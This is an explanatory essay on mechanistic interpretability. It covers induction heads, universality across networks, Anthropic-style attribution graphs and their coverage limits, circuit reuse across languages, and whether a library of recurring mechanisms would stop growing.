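Thousands of rules would be a lot for one board game, but reasonable if the same rules also applied to other tasks or appeared in every network. Researchers need to describe a recurring part only once, and can then refer to it by name. Suppose a full description of a part takes 1,000 bits and a library holds a million parts, so that a name takes 20 bits. If 500 prompts use the part, describing it each time takes 500,000 bits, while describing it once and naming it 500 times takes 11,000.

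### Induction heads

The best-documented recurring circuit is the pair of attention heads that completes "Aunt Sally". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied the later head of the pair, called an induction head, which continues a text of the form A B … A with B.

The earlier head marks B as "preceded by A". At the second A, the induction head scores each earlier position $j$ by

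$$s_j = x^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_j,$$

where $x$ holds the activations at the current position and $x_j$ those at position $j$. The score is high when the current token matches the mark, so the head attends to B. Another matrix, $W_{OV}$, copies B to the current position, which makes the model more likely to predict it.

Neither matrix has to store the fact that "Sally" follows "Aunt". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a table of all possible pairs would have 2.5 billion entries, whereas two heads in GPT-2 Small have about 400,000 weights. Induction heads also work on random strings of tokens. Olsson and colleagues identified them by repeating such strings and checking which heads attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier.

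The circuit needs two layers because the marks must exist before the induction head can use them. Olsson's team examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the model also abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models showed no such change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could match the preceding token, the change appeared in one-layer models too.

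Some induction heads also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier A and B only resemble the later ones. Olsson and colleagues proposed that such heads account for most of what large models learn from their prompts, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with heads that carry a summary of the task in 12 language models. They found that learning from examples in the prompt depended mainly on the task-summary heads, especially in larger models, though many of those heads had started out as induction heads during training. Induction heads are therefore very widespread, but they explain less of this learning than Olsson and colleagues proposed.

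Induction heads may differ more than their shared name suggests. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) calls the evidence for them robust but notes that relatively little is known about their diversity. Researchers can now compare them more easily with a tool for examining what single heads do, which Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) introduced in *HeadVis*. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced pages made with the tool for over 36,000 heads in 37 models.

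### Strong and weak universality

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues suggested in *Zoom In* that similar features and circuits form in different networks, an idea that became known as the universality hypothesis. Their main evidence was that several image classifiers had neurons for detecting curves. If the hypothesis were false, researchers could still describe one network, but they would have to start again with the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* therefore goes too far in claiming that efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed without universality because every network could have its own procedure for the same task.

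The strong form of the universality hypothesis holds that networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, while the weak form holds that they draw on a common set of solutions and that chance determines which ones each network learns. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found support for the weak form in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They trained small networks on tasks that generalise modular addition. The networks all used the same family of methods, but which versions they learned, and in what order, varied with the random starting point.

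Weak universality is nearly as useful as strong universality for keeping a description compact. If a second network added numbers modulo 113 using five different frequencies, a reader who already had the formula for the first network would need only 22 more bits to describe the second.

### Matching parts between models

Individual neurons rarely recur across models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations were most similar over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated this after randomly rotating the other model's neurons. Only 1–5% of neurons had a match that clearly beat this baseline.

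Latents from sparse autoencoders match across models more often than neurons do. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that most latents in a small Pythia model had similar counterparts in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Mamba also had a circuit much like induction, although it stored information about each token one position later. But two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can share only 30% of their latents, so a poor match between models may come from the autoencoders.

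A looser way to compare two models is to check whether they represent the same things as similar, without matching their internal parts. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. They took 1,024 captioned images and found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and each caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the overlap reached only about 0.16. Random neighbours would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the overlap is far above chance, though most neighbours still differ.

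*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that some of the apparent convergence between models' representations comes from the measures used, because wider and deeper networks can score higher without being more alike. After correcting for this with shuffled data, it found that agreement on the overall geometry largely disappeared, while agreement on which inputs lie close together remained. Even perfect agreement on which inputs lie close together would not show that two models compute anything in the same way.

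### Testing for a shared method

Two models may use the same method with different parts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test for this without first working out what the method is. They alter parts of a model that lie outside its circuit for a task, which produces a variant that should still use the same method. They then check whether the model's activations are closer to the variant's or to the other model's, allowing for linear transformations. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of trials in which each model is closer to its own variant, the score is

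$$1-|p_1+p_2-1|.$$

If the models share a method, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. But $p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$ also give a score of 1, so a high score is convincing only if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both near one half.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on six hand-written algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers, and two look for duplicates by counting. With 100 networks for each algorithm, the score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups.

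They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". The average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. For this task, an explanation of Pythia-160M may therefore also apply to Pythia-2.8B.

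This favours the middle position that related models share a method and unrelated ones may not. But models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar whether or not they share a method. Researchers must also find each model's circuit before they can run the test, which is much of the work the test is supposed to save. The larger Pythia models use more components for the same method, so a description of those components still grows with the model.

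### How an attribution graph works

To look for recurring parts in a production model, researchers must first trace its circuits. Attribution graphs, the method used in the Dallas example, do this for one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues run the prompt through the original model and record each attention head's attention pattern. They then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's latents and add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layers' output. With the error nodes, the modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

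Because the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each latent $t$ is a simple sum,

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. Each term becomes a link in the graph. The researchers rescale the links so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and multiply them along each path to measure its influence. If "Dallas" supplied 40% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplied 50% of the input to "Austin", that path would count for 0.2.

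Pruning keeps the nodes and links with the most influence on the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also limits the graph's size before pruning, by tracing only the 7,500 most influential latents.

### How much the graphs cover

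Nobody can interpret an error node, so the influence of these nodes shows how much the graph leaves unexplained. Ameisen's team measures this with two scores. Completeness is the share of inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, that doesn't come from error nodes. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

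Replacement is lower because the unexplained share grows with each step along a path. If latents account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% of a two-step path and 33% of a five-step path. Longer internal computations are therefore likely to be harder to trace. The example comes from the 18-layer research model, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%.

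Unusual prompts can produce many more error nodes. When a user asked Haiku for malware in oddly capitalised and misspelled words, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Shi and colleagues report that removing error nodes from a similar kind of graph severely disrupts the model.

A graph can account for most of the influence and still describe the wrong mechanism. To check, Ameisen's team changed latents and compared the effects in the substitute and original models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The interpretability company Goodfire replicated the method on a known GPT-2 circuit for comparing years. The results broadly supported the method, but Goodfire also found hints that the transcoder divides up the computation differently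 from the model.

Fixing the attention patterns causes another gap. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the standard graph for Haiku links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the step that makes an induction head work. On multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly shows that the model copies the letter B but not how the model recognised B as the right answer.

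*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of latents. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring models' internals, added graphs from the research group OpenMOSS that include interpretable attention units. These graphs are for Qwen3-1.7B, which is far smaller than a frontier model.

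*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits without a transcoder, using ordinary MLP neurons, and finds that these are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders. Neurons are the same for every researcher who studies a model, so using them would make it easier to count which parts recur. However, Ameisen's team had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder latents on its own measures.

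The graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even for those, their findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic has since used the method on much more capable models. In February 2026, it reported experimenting with attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most recent frontier models known to have been traced. A graph of one worrying response can help such an assessment even if it covers little of the model.

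### Reuse across tasks and languages

Some circuits serve several tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) compares two circuits in GPT-2 Medium. One chooses between names, as in the "Mary" and "John" sentences, and the other reports the colour of an object from a list. The two circuits share about 78% of their attention heads.

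In Haiku, the clearest reuse is between languages. Lindsey's team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, latents for "small" and "opposite" led to "large", while separate latents tracked the language. Of the 27 latents in the groups the team considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. The team had selected these groups, so the proportions probably overstate the overlap across whole graphs.

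The experiments on the original model are stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the "opposite" latents with "synonym" latents from an English prompt, and the model then gave a suitable synonym in each language. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the output language, while leaving the rest of the computation intact. The "synonym" latents needed about four times their usual strength to take effect, so the swap may not reproduce a normal computation exactly.

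Independent parts like these can make a description much shorter. With two operations, 1,000 adjectives and 50 languages, there are 100,000 possible questions but only 1,052 parts to list. A full description would still need the words in each language and a way to handle the exceptions.

To see whether sharing was more general, the researchers compared the latents active on paragraphs and their translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Latents in the middle layers were often shared, while those near the beginning and end were mostly specific to one language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of latents shared between languages is more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model. If sharing keeps increasing with model size, larger models could have shorter descriptions relative to what they can do, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

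Latents can also carry over between prompts in the same language. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often activates latents for a word that could end the second line, such as "rabbit", before it starts that line. The researchers inserted latents for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found such planning in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks the right latents.

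### Same label, different job

A list of latents can make reuse look greater than it is. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that both activate on green-related text and promote green-related words. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second had no effect. When the model had to give green's hexadecimal code, the notation for colours on web pages, suppressing the second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

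The two latents differed in which later latents they influenced. The researchers identified those later latents by multiplying each connection's strength by a measure of how often the two latents it links are active together. They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 groups of three to five similar latents and tested whether it could pick the one that would change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.446 with the usual information about each latent and 0.355 when it also saw these connections. A library entry therefore needs to include connections, though much of a latent's effect remains unpredictable even with them.

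A latent's effect can also depend on context. When Haiku calculates (4 + 5) × 3, the latents for "4 + 5" both promote the answer "9" and activate later latents that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other latents, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger.

Some arrangements of latents recur even when the particular latents differ. In many of Haiku's graphs, one group of latents affects another both directly and through an intermediate step, like the feed-forward loops in *E. coli*. Another common arrangement is a default response that other latents can switch off. For example, latents for familiar names suppress Haiku's latents for being unable to answer a question. Lindsey and colleagues present these as informal observations. Biologists compare how often such patterns occur in real networks and in randomly rewired ones. A similar test would be useful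 here because a graph with tens of thousands of links will contain many such loops by chance.

### Whether the library stops growing

If most prompts reuse parts already in the library, it should grow more and more slowly as researchers trace new prompts. No published study seems to have measured this for a large language model. The theory of quanta does give a prediction, though. If the $k$-th most used mechanism has a share of uses $p_k\propto k^{-(a+1)}$, the expected number of different mechanisms seen after $n$ uses is

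$$\sum_k\big[1-(1-p_k)^n\big],$$

which grows roughly as $n^{1/(a+1)}$. This is because a mechanism is likely to have appeared once $n$ exceeds $1/p_k$. At $a=1$, doubling the number of uses makes the library about 1.4 times as large. At the two values of $a$ estimated from scaling laws, 0.34 and 0.076, the factors are about 1.7 and 1.9. Growth slows in each case but doesn't stop, and at the lowest value almost every new batch of prompts would need nearly as many new entries as the last.

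The existing evidence is too scattered to choose between these values. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 of the ten million latents were prominent on two-digit addition. If every task needed that many latents of its own, about 3,400 tasks would use up the dictionary. The reuse of addition latents in tables and citations shows that tasks share some latents, but the twelve prompts ending in "during" had no "during" latent in common.

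Researchers could measure the growth by tracing a random sample of prompts and counting the new latents in each graph. They would have to repeat the count with larger dictionaries, because any finite dictionary eventually runs out of new latents, whatever the model does. They would also have to include the prompts whose graphs they can't interpret, which make up about three quarters of the total and may rely most on rare mechanisms.
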